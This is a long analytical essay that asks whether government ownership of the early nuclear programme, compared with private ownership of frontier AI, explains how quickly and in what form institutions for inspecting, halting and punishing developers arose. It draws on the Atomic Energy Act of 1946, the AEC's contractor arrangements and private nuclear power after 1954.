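# State-owned nuclear development and privately developed AI: how ownership shaped the institutions that govern them

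## The claim that ownership shaped the institutions

The United States government built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, a secret programme during the Second World War. In 1946 Congress put the programme under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google developed and own frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time. Its early governance in the United States consisted largely of voluntary pledges that the companies began making in 2023. Several writers on AI policy argue that AI is harder to control than nuclear technology was because private firms, rather than the state, developed it.

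Most comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons concern international matters, such as treaties or an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The narrower claim about ownership concerns how a government comes to control the developers on its own territory. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) consider establishing this control the harder and more urgent task.

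### The argument in steps

Its proponents rarely spell the argument out. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. The federal government paid for the bomb and directed its construction, so at the end of the war it already owned the plants, the plutonium and enriched uranium, and the secrets.
2. Congress could therefore hand nearly everything to one agency by a single statute. Few private owners stood in the way.
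3. That agency then governed its own property. It needed nobody's consent to inspect a reactor or shut it down.
4. Private firms built frontier AI. They own the models, employ the people who understand them, and buy or rent the computer chips.
5. A government that wants to see inside such a firm must either ask or pass a law that compels it. Asking is quicker and provokes less opposition, so governments began by asking.

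The government was still making requests of AI companies well after the first pledges. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked some of them to let the government review powerful new models 30 days before release, according to the editors' introduction to Ferguson's *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026).

The argument is weakest where it infers delay from private ownership. Governments regularly regulate private property, and private ownership does not prevent a legislature from acting within a year. The argument must also assume that private owners resist regulation, or that they know so much more than officials that officials cannot write good rules without them. That assumption is plausible, and the argument depends mostly on it.

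The part about knowledge has some support. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or know-how behind advanced AI. Firms worldwide built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, and governments built two. Participants in a forecasting session described in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* doubted that Washington could manage AI directly, as it had managed Cold War programmes, because the talent is specialised and dispersed and private firms already lead.

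But the government of 1942 lacked expertise too. Poneman (2024), in *Putting [the Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, recounts that Roosevelt knew federal officials did not have the technical or managerial capacity to build the bomb, so he enlisted the industrial companies DuPont and Union Carbide. A lack of government expertise therefore does not by itself leave a technology in private hands. Nuclear technology stayed in public hands in the 1940s because the state commissioned the work, paid for it and kept title to the results.

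### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

*AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*, published by Homeland Security Newswire in September 2026, makes the claim most plainly. It says that states, not private industry, developed nuclear technology, "so" regulation and control were "more straightforward" than they are now, but it gives no case history to support the causal link. It also notes that state control did not prevent nuclear accidents, citing the "demon core", a sphere of plutonium at the government's Los Alamos laboratory. Two physicists died after separate accidents with it in 1945 and 1946.

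Two commentaries on the Genesis Mission, a Trump administration plan to combine Department of Energy resources with those of technology companies, draw the contrast more sharply. A writer in the South China Morning Post argues that the United States has sunk from "sovereign owner" to "mere tenant", and treats this as a loss of state capacity. The CAFE commentary contrasts a government-owned bomb, built for a war that Congress had declared, with a platform whose commercial terms the government and its private partners have yet to settle. Both pieces are polemics against a particular policy, and while they describe the change in ownership adequately, they offer little on whether it delayed any institution.

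A more cautious version of the claim appears in an essay that *Foreign Affairs* published in September 2026, which circulates in Russian translation as Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* ("The problem of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI"). The essay notes that states designed and built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies with strong commercial incentives build most AI and move faster than states can regulate. It treats this as one difference among several. Officials can track and count nuclear materials far more easily than the components of AI, and nuclear technology has a fairly limited range of uses. The essay also gives weight to a factor unrelated to ownership, which is that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. The Romanian summary in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model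 pentru guvernarea IA* reports the same differences.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language studies, found through academic databases and the web, that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz lists several differences that recur in these studies. One is that private industry dominates AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its early years, a point for which she cites two works from 2024. The others are that AI software is intangible, that AI progresses quickly, that it is difficult to monitor, and that there is no shared view of its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima.

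Hatz lists ownership as a recurring difference between the nuclear and AI cases, but this does not test whether ownership shaped the institutions, and she does not claim that it does. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations for AI, so writers who simply dismiss the comparison are probably under-represented. She concludes that the comparison is still useful despite the differences. Even a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can teach something, because one has to work out why it would fail.

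### Reservations about the comparison

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) contend that AI is a general-purpose technology so unlike nuclear technology that basing policy on the analogy is a conceptual mistake. They mainly object to borrowing nuclear institutions for AI, which leaves open the historical question of why the two sets of institutions came out so differently. But AI's generality may explain part of the difference credited to ownership, because a legislature can more easily write a statute for a handful of plants that make bomb material than for software that millions of people use for unrelated purposes.

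Klyman and Piliero add a physical reason. A civilian reactor can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so officials can draw a line between peaceful and military work. They find no such line in AI, where the system that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. A company that releases a model openly can do little to stop its spread.

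The American nuclear programme of 1946 differed from today's AI industry in more than its owner. It used different materials, and its bombs had recently destroyed two cities. Any of these differences could explain why Congress acted so quickly, so a comparison of just two technologies cannot show how much ownership mattered. In Hatz's review, Ord notes that there are no direct counterfactuals in history, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn about reasoning from a sample of one. Better evidence would come from cases where ownership varies and the technology does not. Nuclear power is one, since Congress let private companies into the field in 1954. Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, is another, because publicly funded laboratories and private firms both worked on it.

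In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies to the American president. The president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that may later enable great harm. But the president is elected and can be impeached or removed under the 25th Amendment, and the military can refuse an unlawful order. AI executives, she argues, have no democratic mandate and answer to investors and shareholders. She concludes that corporate goodwill is not a sound policy and that oversight has to cover every developer. Her reasoning implies that private ownership makes binding rules more necessary, however it affects their timing.

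Gibbons's other reservation concerns what the Department of Defense calls surety, the practice of keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Nuclear-armed states try to keep anyone else from getting their weapons, whereas an AI company makes money by selling its product to as many people as possible. She acknowledges that firms have taken modest precautions, such as Anthropic's initial release of Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group so that trusted users could fix security weaknesses. Nationalisation, which some advocate, would not remove the difficulty if the government kept selling the product widely.

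### Owning, operating, regulating and licensing

Talk of "state control" runs together four arrangements that can exist separately.

Ownership is legal title. The federal government owned the Hanford works in Washington State, which made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb.

Operation is the daily running of a plant or laboratory. DuPont ran the wartime reactors at Hanford under a government contract but did not own them.

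Regulation means that a public authority sets and enforces rules for what others own or run. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for commercial power stations. Klyman and Piliero report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a similar agency for AI.

Licensing is a strict form of regulation that makes an activity unlawful until the authority permits it. For example, an electricity company may not start a new reactor until the commission grants it a licence.

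These distinctions affect which conclusions the nuclear precedent can support. Private firms did much of the work on the bomb, so nuclear development differs from AI mainly in who held title and gave the orders, and only partly in who employed the engineers. Someone who wants AI "treated like nuclear technology" may mean licensing, which would leave every AI company in private hands, or a state takeover of the companies, and evidence that one worked does not show that the other would.

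### The powers to look, to stop and to punish

Whatever the arrangement, a government that wants to control a dangerous technology needs to be able to inspect a developer's work, block or halt it, and penalise breaches. A US policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), describes a similar system, in which government agencies would define levels of hazard, independent examiners would work inside the companies, and firms that hid known risks would face consequences.

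The L.A. Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) separates learning about new risks from imposing binding rules and penalties, and argues that AI executives who call for regulation mostly mean the learning. That is a fair warning about the word "regulation", but it still puts stopping and punishing in one category, and one power can exist without the other. For example, a court may fine a company for a harmful release that no official had the authority to prevent.

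An owner already has the first two powers. The state could enter its own plutonium works and close them whenever it chose. Ownership helps less with punishment, because a government can prosecute a spy or drop a contractor but gains little by fining itself. A state can also gain such a power without ownership. The proposal cites the Defense Contract Management Agency, which stations staff inside private weapons plants to watch work in progress and can do so because the Pentagon is the customer.

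In each case from 1946 to 2026, then, the dates to compare are those on which each power began. A power counts as binding only if it rests on law and the government can enforce it without the developer's consent. Access that a company grants voluntarily may be valuable and should be dated separately, but the company can withdraw it.

### "Slower" and "different"

The argument could support two conclusions, and people who make it tend to shift between them. One, "slower", is that binding powers arrive later because the owners are private. A delay alone would not establish this, since it might come from the absence of a disaster or from the nature of software.

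Institutions that govern state-owned and private technology get their powers in different ways, with different strengths and gaps. An agency that owns its reactors can shut one down immediately, but it is judging its own work. A regulator of private firms may wait years for a law that gives it authority and then face those firms in court, though it has no plants of its own to defend. According to the L.A. Times contributor, industries that regulate themselves do so largely because they fear disaster and stricter rules, but the American government may have lost the ability to threaten such rules credibly.

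Both conclusions could be true, and "slower" also depends on the starting date. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act less than a year after Hiroshima but more than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938. Several of the studies that Hatz reviewed compare AI's present to the years from 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945. On that reading, AI governance is not obviously late, because AI has not yet had an equivalent of the event that prompted the nuclear statute. OpenAI's public release of ChatGPT in autumn 2022, nearly four years before October 2026, is a reasonable starting point for AI because many legislators first paid attention to the technology then, though the companies had been training large models for some years before.

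## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the agency it created

The Army had controlled American nuclear work for three years before Congress held a hearing on it. In August 1942 the Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name, and General Leslie Groves took charge that September. The project had spent about $2 billion by the end of the war. Because the government owned the programme, Groves could already inspect the work or halt it by order. When legislators took up the subject in autumn 1945, they had to decide which officials would inherit his powers and how far to extend them over people who had never worked for the project.

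### From the Army to a civilian commission

Officials began drafting a law on atomic energy before the public knew about the bomb. In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee to advise President Truman on atomic matters. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* traces the first bill to the committee's members and two lawyers who worked with them. On 3 October 1945, eight weeks after Hiroshima, Truman sent Congress a message supporting the bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced.

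The May-Johnson bill would have created a commission with custody of every relevant plant, material, patent and contract. A full-time administrator and a deputy would have run it, and in some circumstances the president could have appointed military officers to those posts. May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, planned a single day of hearings, on 9 October. Groves spoke for the bill, and Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research, also favoured domestic controls. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw no pressing problem with the bill.

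Many scientists further down the project objected. Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and Edward Condon protested against the one-day hearing, and groups at several laboratories organised what became the Federation of American Scientists, with a Washington office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labour federation, backed them. May gave way and added a second day of hearings on 18 October. Scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge told his committee that the proposed commission would escape outside criticism, because its security rules could hide the information critics needed. That objection applied almost as well to the agency that Congress eventually created.

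Truman then dropped the bill. A special Senate committee spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics, with Condon as its adviser, and around the turn of the year its chairman, Brien McMahon of Connecticut, proposed a bill for a commission of five civilians. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, the senators made the bill's section on information stricter. The military kept some influence through an amendment won by Senator Arthur Vandenberg, which gave the War and Navy departments a liaison committee that could take complaints to the president. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the official history of the agency's early years, credits Vandenberg and Senator Eugene Millikin with rewriting major sections and getting the bill through negotiations with the House. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

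Both bills kept the bomb plants and materials in government ownership, and most of the ten-month debate was about whether the military or civilians should control them. The Army kept running everything in the meantime, so the delay left no gap in control. When a legislature spends ten months debating how to govern a privately owned technology, no government body is already running it.

The handover took another five months. At the end of October Truman named the commissioners of the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with David Lilienthal as chairman. Lilienthal had headed the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that generated and sold electricity. The commissioners first met on 13 November and spent two weeks touring the sites. Truman's executive order transferred the project's property and civilian employees. It also required other agencies to give the AEC an inventory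 of what they held, according to the Office of the Federal Register's text. The AEC took over at midnight on 31 December 1946.

### Plants, plutonium and uranium ore

Sections 4 and 5 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the state monopoly. They made it unlawful for anyone but the government to own a plant that produced fissionable material, except for research facilities too small to make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Act defined fissionable material as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and any similar material that the AEC added to the list.

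The Act also gave the AEC ownership of all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later. Anyone who owned some when the Act became law received compensation, and the AEC could let them keep it in a laboratory on loan. Sixty days after the Act took effect, possessing it without permission became a crime.

These sections were the strongest form of the power to stop, because they banned the private activity and offered no licence for it. The Act backed them with a power to punish. Anyone who wilfully broke the rules on plants, possession or weapons faced up to $10,000 in fines, five years in prison, or both. An offender who meant to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if the jury recommended it. The AEC could also ask a court to forbid a violation before it happened.

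Congress treated uranium ore differently, reserving deposits on public land for the government while leaving existing private mines with their owners. But once ore had left the ground, nobody could transfer more than trivial amounts without a licence from the AEC. The agency could demand reports on who held and shipped ore, inspect land for deposits without the landowner's consent, and take what it needed in return for payment.

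The government therefore gained binding powers to inspect and stop work with a privately owned material, and to punish violations, on the same day that it confirmed its title to a publicly owned one. Private ownership did not delay these powers, but this is weaker evidence than it may appear. There were few American uranium miners, and most of the wartime ore had come from the Belgian Congo, so the miners had far less influence than a large industry would.

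Section 7 regulated civilian uses of atomic energy before a civilian industry existed. The AEC could license such a use only after it had reported on the likely social and economic effects, the president had sent the report to Congress, and Congress had then been in session for ninety days. The AEC could revoke a licence, and if the business threatened to become a monopoly, it had to refuse the licence or attach conditions. No licence could cover activities that produced fissionable material. Reactors fuelled with natural or lightly enriched uranium produce plutonium, which is fissionable, so this clause kept power companies from owning them until Congress rewrote the law in 1954.

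The Act's prohibitions applied to any "person". The definitions at the end of the Act extended this term to companies, universities, state governments and other federal agencies, but not to the AEC or its staff on authorised duties, so no prosecutor could charge the AEC with unlawful possession of plutonium. The AEC also wrote the health and safety standards for handling the material, and it was by far the largest handler.

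### Secrets and patents

Section 10 created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, unless the AEC decided that publication would do no harm. The definition applied regardless of who had produced the information. On a plain reading, a chemist who worked out a separation process with private money, and had never signed a government contract, held restricted data. Lawyers later called such information "born secret".

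The penalties for disclosing restricted data matched those for plutonium offenses. Someone who passed on the data with reason to believe that it would injure the United States or help a foreign country faced up to ten years in prison. If prosecutors proved intent to do either, the maximum rose to twenty years, and a jury could recommend death if the aim was to injure the United States. Only the Attorney General could order a prosecution, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to investigate all suspected violations.

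The Act directed the AEC to encourage scientific publication and barred it from adding its own secrecy clauses to research contracts, but it also allowed the death penalty for disclosure. The National WWII Museum's claim that the scientists' campaign loosened the limits on sharing knowledge is therefore hard to accept for weapons and reactors.

But these penalties did not apply to the most famous atomic spies, Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. The government had charged them under the Espionage Act of 1917 for passing on wartime secrets, and a judge sentenced them to death. In June 1953 their lawyers argued that the sentence was invalid because the 1946 Act allowed a death sentence only when a jury recommended one. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the spying had taken place before the Act, and the Rosenbergs were executed.

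Patents were the main private property that the Act took away. Congress divided them by use:

- It revoked any patent useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and banned new ones.
- Where an invention also had ordinary uses, the patent survived, but its owner could not enforce it against anyone who used the invention for weapons or fissionable material.
- Patents gave no protection against use in nuclear research.
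- For civilian nuclear uses, the AEC could declare a patent "affected with the public interest". Any licensee could then use it for a reasonable royalty, and no court could order the licensee to stop.

Owners of existing patents were entitled to "just compensation". They applied to a Patent Compensation Board made up of AEC employees, who considered how useful and novel the invention was, what it had cost, and how much of that cost the federal government had paid. Owners who rejected the sum could take half of it and sue the government for more. Later inventors had no right to compensation but could receive a discretionary award. Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues held a 1940 American patent on slowing neutrons, a process most reactors depend on. The government paid about $300,000 for it in 1953.

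The patent rules kept private owners from blocking the government and gave it some power to see what they had invented. Anyone who invented something useful for producing fissionable material or for weapons had to describe it to the AEC within sixty days, or apply for a patent, and the Patent Office had to forward all relevant applications to the AEC.

### Congress's power over its own agency

Because the AEC owned the plants and controlled the information about them, outsiders would find it hard to judge, so Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to the committee. It could summon witnesses, demand documents and hire technical experts, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed".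 The committee could not itself shut down a reactor or punish a contractor, but it influenced the AEC through legislation and through its Senate members' votes on the president's nominees.

The committee first used that influence in the hearings on the commissioners, which Hewlett and Duncan describe. The hearings opened on 27 January 1947, almost four weeks after the commissioners had begun running the programme. Vandenberg told Lilienthal that he would not accept a single closed door to the committee or to the military liaison officers. The next day he softened this and said he hoped the committee's members would never learn any atomic secrets. Senator Kenneth McKellar, who was not on the committee but had an old grudge over the TVA, spent weeks trying to show that Lilienthal sympathised with communism. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, the chairman, objected to the salaries of senior staff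 and asked for FBI reports on the principal appointees.

The congressional committee's Senate members approved Lilienthal by eight votes to one on 10 March. That morning the commissioners were meeting in private over an alarming FBI file on Oppenheimer, who now chaired their scientific advisory committee. The file described his brother's past Communist membership and his wife's radical background. Hewlett and Duncan judge that Lilienthal probably thought any mention of it to the senators would revive the panic. In its third month, the agency was already not fully meeting its duty to keep the congressional committee informed, although the committee had subpoena powers and was sitting across town. The full Senate confirmed Lilienthal in April, twenty months after Hiroshima.

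### Running government plants through private contractors

The AEC owned the plants, but its own staff operated few of them. According to the *Initial Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1947), the Manhattan District had more than 5,000 direct employees, military and civilian, at the time of the transfer, while its contractors had more than 50,000 people working in its installations. For every government employee, there were roughly ten on a company or university payroll. The report also lists who ran each site in January 1947.

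| Site | Work | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee, electromagnetic plant | Separating uranium-235 | Tennessee Eastman |
| Oak Ridge, gaseous diffusion plant | Separating uranium-235 | Carbide and Carbon Chemicals |
| Oak Ridge, Clinton Laboratories | General nuclear research | Monsanto Chemical |
| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium | General Electric |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Weapons research | University of California |
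| Argonne, Chicago | Research, as successor to the wartime Metallurgical Laboratory | University of Chicago |

The AEC inherited contractor operation from the wartime project, according to *The Atomic Energy Commission*, a history of the agency. Section 4 of the Act required every contract to produce fissionable material to oblige the company to report whatever the AEC asked for, submit to frequent inspection and obey all its safety and security regulations. The company could not subcontract any of the work without permission. Each year the president set the amount of fissionable material to produce, so General Electric did not decide how much plutonium to make at Hanford.

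Security clearances gave the AEC some control over who worked on its contracts. A contractor had to agree in writing that nobody would see restricted data until the FBI had investigated that person's character, associations and loyalty, and the AEC had approved. A company could therefore hire an engineer but be unable to assign him to work that required restricted data. Wartime staff could keep working while the FBI completed its investigations. The AEC's report for 1950 included its clearance criteria as an appendix.

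In practice the AEC inspected and halted work mostly through its contracts, as a customer and landlord, rather than through the courts. Robert Bacher, the only physicist among the commissioners, went to Los Alamos around New Year 1947 to inspect the nation's stockpile of atomic weapons. That April, Lilienthal told Truman that there were very few bombs and none was assembled.

The arrangement also had weaknesses familiar to regulators of private firms. The people who understood the plants worked for the contractors. When the AEC took over, it told its inherited staff to carry on as before, and it drew its scientific advisers, including DuPont's chief chemist, from the wartime programme.

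Contractors could also bargain, because the government had to persuade companies to run its plants. General Electric agreed to run Hanford after DuPont left in 1946, and according to Hewlett and Duncan, Groves had promised it a new atomic laboratory in return. Monsanto gave up the Clinton laboratory in 1947.

The AEC's headquarters was small and far from the sites it oversaw. Y-12 National Security Complex's *AEC and Oak Ridge Operations* describes how the agency moved the centre of authority from Oak Ridge to Washington and planned to control the sites through field offices. The agency grew quickly once the Korean War began. In a cover story during that expansion, Time valued its plant and equipment at $2.17 billion, more than those of General Motors, and remarked that never did "so many trust so few so blindly". Secrecy still constrained the agency's official historians decades later. They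 had full access to the files, but in 1972 they could not print the number of weapons that officials had argued over, and they had to invent a name for one type of hydrogen bomb because the real name remained classified.

### Whether ownership explains the speed

The bombing of Hiroshima, rather than government ownership, could explain why the United States passed a law within a year, and the behaviour of other governments supports this explanation. France created an atomic energy commission in October 1945, ten weeks after the bombing, when it had no working reactor and no enriched uranium. Britain passed an Atomic Energy Act in November 1946. Neither owned anything like the American plutonium works at Hanford, yet both acted on much the same schedule, so ownership probably did not determine when the United States acted.

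The US Army's wartime biological weapons programme also suggests that ownership could give the government control without producing a public institution. The government owned the programme, which was centred on Camp Detrick in Maryland, just as it owned the atomic bomb project. But its weapons had not been used on any city, and few citizens knew about it. Congress never put it under a civilian commission, and the Army ran it until President Nixon ended the offensive work in 1969.

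A disaster can also move Congress to regulate private owners. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 Americans. By June 1938, manufacturers had to submit evidence of safety to the government before selling a new drug. Congress took less time to respond than it later took to pass the Atomic Energy Act. But reformers had been trying to pass a drug bill since 1933 against manufacturers' resistance, and that earlier delay fits the ownership argument.

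Wartime secrecy kept atomic energy out of politics until officials had a draft bill ready. It also left most legislators dependent on the War Department for their facts, which made May's plan for one day of hearings possible. Once scientists began to speak in public, resentment of the secrecy helped defeat his bill. Fear of losing the secret of the bomb then probably made a government monopoly easier to accept.

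Government funding is hard to separate from government ownership, but it does not always lead to it. Bush's wartime research office let many of its contractors keep patents on inventions the government had financed, while the atomic contracts generally let the government decide who would own the inventions. Officials chose these stricter terms years before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act.

There was also no nuclear industry to object, in large part because the government owned the bomb plants. The missing industry was therefore more a way that ownership had its effect than a separate cause. The contractors had no bomb plants of their own to lose, and DuPont had built Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Opposition did appear where private property was at risk. In July 1946 the House struck out the patent section, and the Senate's negotiators had to restore it. The dispute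 delayed the bill by only days, perhaps because hardly any company's business yet depended on such patents.

The law was easier to write and enforce because it governed a physical material, but the federal government does not automatically control every scarce and dangerous substance. Radium had killed factory workers who painted watch dials with it in the 1920s, and private firms owned and sold it. The definitions in the 1946 Act did not cover radium, and it did not come under federal licensing until a 2005 law. The most likely reason is that nobody can make a bomb from radium, though its private owners may have helped keep it off the agenda.

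Vandenberg's reasoning in 1947 suggests that Congress inherited public ownership but also had a reason to keep it. Some of his fellow Republicans attacked Lilienthal as an enemy of private property. By Hewlett and Duncan's account, Vandenberg thought the country had no choice but to keep atomic energy in public hands until an international agreement could control it. He saw public ownership as a temporary response to the danger.

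On this evidence, Hiroshima explains the timing of the Act better than ownership does, but ownership explains more about its content. Because the government already owned the plants, Congress could create a monopoly without buying out an industry, and the government kept control of the plants throughout the year of debate and handover.

### What ownership did not prevent

Accidents and harmful releases continued under the new agency. In December 1949 operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in a secret experiment to help the United States detect Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind learned of it only in the 1980s. In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, and fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC,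 played down the danger in public. In both cases, the government officials who had full power to stop the work wanted it to go ahead, and secrecy kept others from objecting in time.

The monopoly did not last abroad either. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, three years after the Act. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had passed the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb in 1945, when the Army was in charge of security. His spying sped up the Soviet project, though Soviet scientists would very likely have built a bomb without it. The Act's controls also applied to allies. Congress barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until it declared that effective international safeguards existed, and the secrecy rules cut off cooperation on weapons. Britain, whose scientists had worked on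 the wartime project, decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952.

Civilian control of the finished weapons also weakened. The Act put production under the AEC but let the president direct the agency to deliver weapons to the armed forces. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that from the Eisenhower administration onward the military had custody of nearly every weapon in the stockpile, although it could not use one without presidential authority.

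### International control

American officials tried to extend public ownership to the whole world. In the U.S. State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (16 March 1946), a board of consultants led by Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control uranium supplies and own or run the dangerous plants. The consultants, who included Oppenheimer and a Monsanto executive, reasoned that inspectors alone could not reliably police plants under national control. They warned that adopting the plan would take considerable time and putting it into operation would take more.

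Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had made his representative, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the Baruch Plan in the last days of December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. Congress had allowed for an international agreement in section 8 of the Act, under which any later agreement would override conflicting parts of the American law.

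No comparable international institution appeared for a decade. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, entered into force in 1970, more than twenty-three years after Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. Even then, the agency's inspectors could enter a country's plants only under agreements its government had accepted. They could report a breach, and the matter could go to the Security Council, but they had no authority to close a reactor.

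The ownership argument explains part of this lag. No international authority already held the plants, as the Army had in the United States. The Soviet government was building its own plants and would have had to surrender them to an outside body, while the United States proposed to keep its bombs until that body was operating. Governments were therefore in roughly the position of private developers facing a regulator. They knew more about their own plants than any inspector could, and outsiders could enter only with their consent. But the rivalry between Washington and Moscow would have made agreement difficult under any system of ownership.

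## Nuclear power in private hands after 1954

In August 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act and let companies own nuclear power reactors for the first time. The AEC stayed in charge and the materials were as dangerous as before, so the change is a fair test of the effect of ownership within one technology. The test is imperfect because the new owners wanted power stations rather than bomb plants, and because the AEC had been responsible for its own reactors since 1947.

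### Why Congress admitted private owners

Few people in 1954 thought the country needed nuclear electricity soon. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) traces the new law mostly to Cold War rivalry. Britain was making progress, and officials feared that the Soviet Union might build working power stations first. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1953 that countries short of electricity would drift towards Moscow if that happened. President Eisenhower also wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses.

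Electricity companies and equipment makers wanted a new law because, they told Congress in 1953, they could make no progress while the government kept the technical data secret. The 1946 monopoly also barred them from owning a power reactor or the material to fuel it. They needed Congress's permission to enter the industry, so Congress could set the terms.

The 1954 Act allowed companies to own and run power reactors under licence and gave them access to much of the nuclear data. It required the AEC to encourage an industry and protect the public from radiation. The government kept title to all "special nuclear material", the Act's new name for plutonium and enriched uranium, including any plutonium that formed inside a company's own reactor. The government also remained the normal owner of the plants that made such material, and it still is under *42 USC 2061*, with exceptions that include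 small research facilities and licensed plants.

The AEC could inspect private reactors from the start, and nobody could lawfully build or run one without its permission. It could punish violations by revoking a licence or, if they were wilful, referring them for criminal prosecution. It could not impose civil fines until Congress gave it that authority in 1969, so for fifteen years it had few penalties between a reprimand and closing a plant.

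### Construction permit and operating licence

According to Mattson's (2021) presentation on the history of reactor regulation, the AEC set up a licensing division in March 1955 under a lawyer, Harold Price, and issued its reactor rules the following January. In May 1956, about twenty months after the Act, it granted construction permits for two large plants, Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York. No company yet had a power reactor running.

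Each reactor needed two permissions:

1. The company submitted its proposed site, construction plans and safety features.
2. The AEC's staff reviewed them. So did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts who worked for the agency part-time.
3. The commissioners read both opinions. If they found "reasonable assurance" that a plant of that general type could run at that site without undue risk to the public, they issued a construction permit.
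4. The company built the plant, settled the open technical questions and submitted a final design.
5. The AEC reviewed the safety case again. Only if it found that the finished plant gave the public adequate protection could it issue an operating licence, which allowed the company to load fuel.

The AEC divided the licensing decision because nobody knew enough to make it all at once. Engineers were proposing several types of reactor and had little experience of running any of them, so the staff could not write one set of standards. They judged each application separately instead. The drawback was that a company could spend millions of dollars on a plant before the agency decided whether it was safe to run.

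The AEC took its radiation limits for workers from the National Committee on Radiation Protection, a private group of experts with no legal authority. The committee had published recommended maximum doses, which companies could ignore. The AEC made these limits binding on every licensee in rules that took effect in February 1957, and it set the limit for the public near a licensed plant at one-tenth of the workers' limit.

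The AEC's own reactors did not go through this licensing process, so private owners faced a more formal check than the government did, at least on paper. Since 1947 a committee under the physicist Edward Teller had advised on the safety of the AEC's reactors, and Teller recalled that friends called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. But it advised the same agency that wanted the reactors built, and outsiders had no right to a hearing.

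### What owning the fuel added

Even with a licence, a company depended on the AEC for fuel. The AEC's plants were the only American source of enriched uranium, and the agency leased the fuel to companies while keeping title to it. Government ownership therefore gave the AEC control over the supply and price of fuel, in addition to its licensing power. Companies could not sell the fuel, pledge it to a bank or keep the plutonium their reactors made. These restrictions helped keep bomb material out of commerce and had less to do with reactor safety.

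The AEC used its ownership of reactor fuel partly as a subsidy. Under a programme announced in January 1955, it offered to waive fuel charges for seven years for companies that built demonstration plants. Early reactor owners did not have to buy their fuel, which lowered the cost of entering the business.

The AEC's strongest power over the fuel came from the Act's licensing provisions. If it revoked a licence, it could take back the fuel immediately. In cases of extreme importance to safety or defence, it could seize the fuel or run the plant before holding a hearing.

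Those powers outlasted government ownership. In August 1964 President Johnson signed the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), which ended the requirement that the government own all such material. Section 20 preserved the AEC's authority to regulate the material and the plants that used it. In his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), Johnson said that compulsory federal ownership was no longer appropriate for a growing civilian industry and that the government would keep the control it needed.

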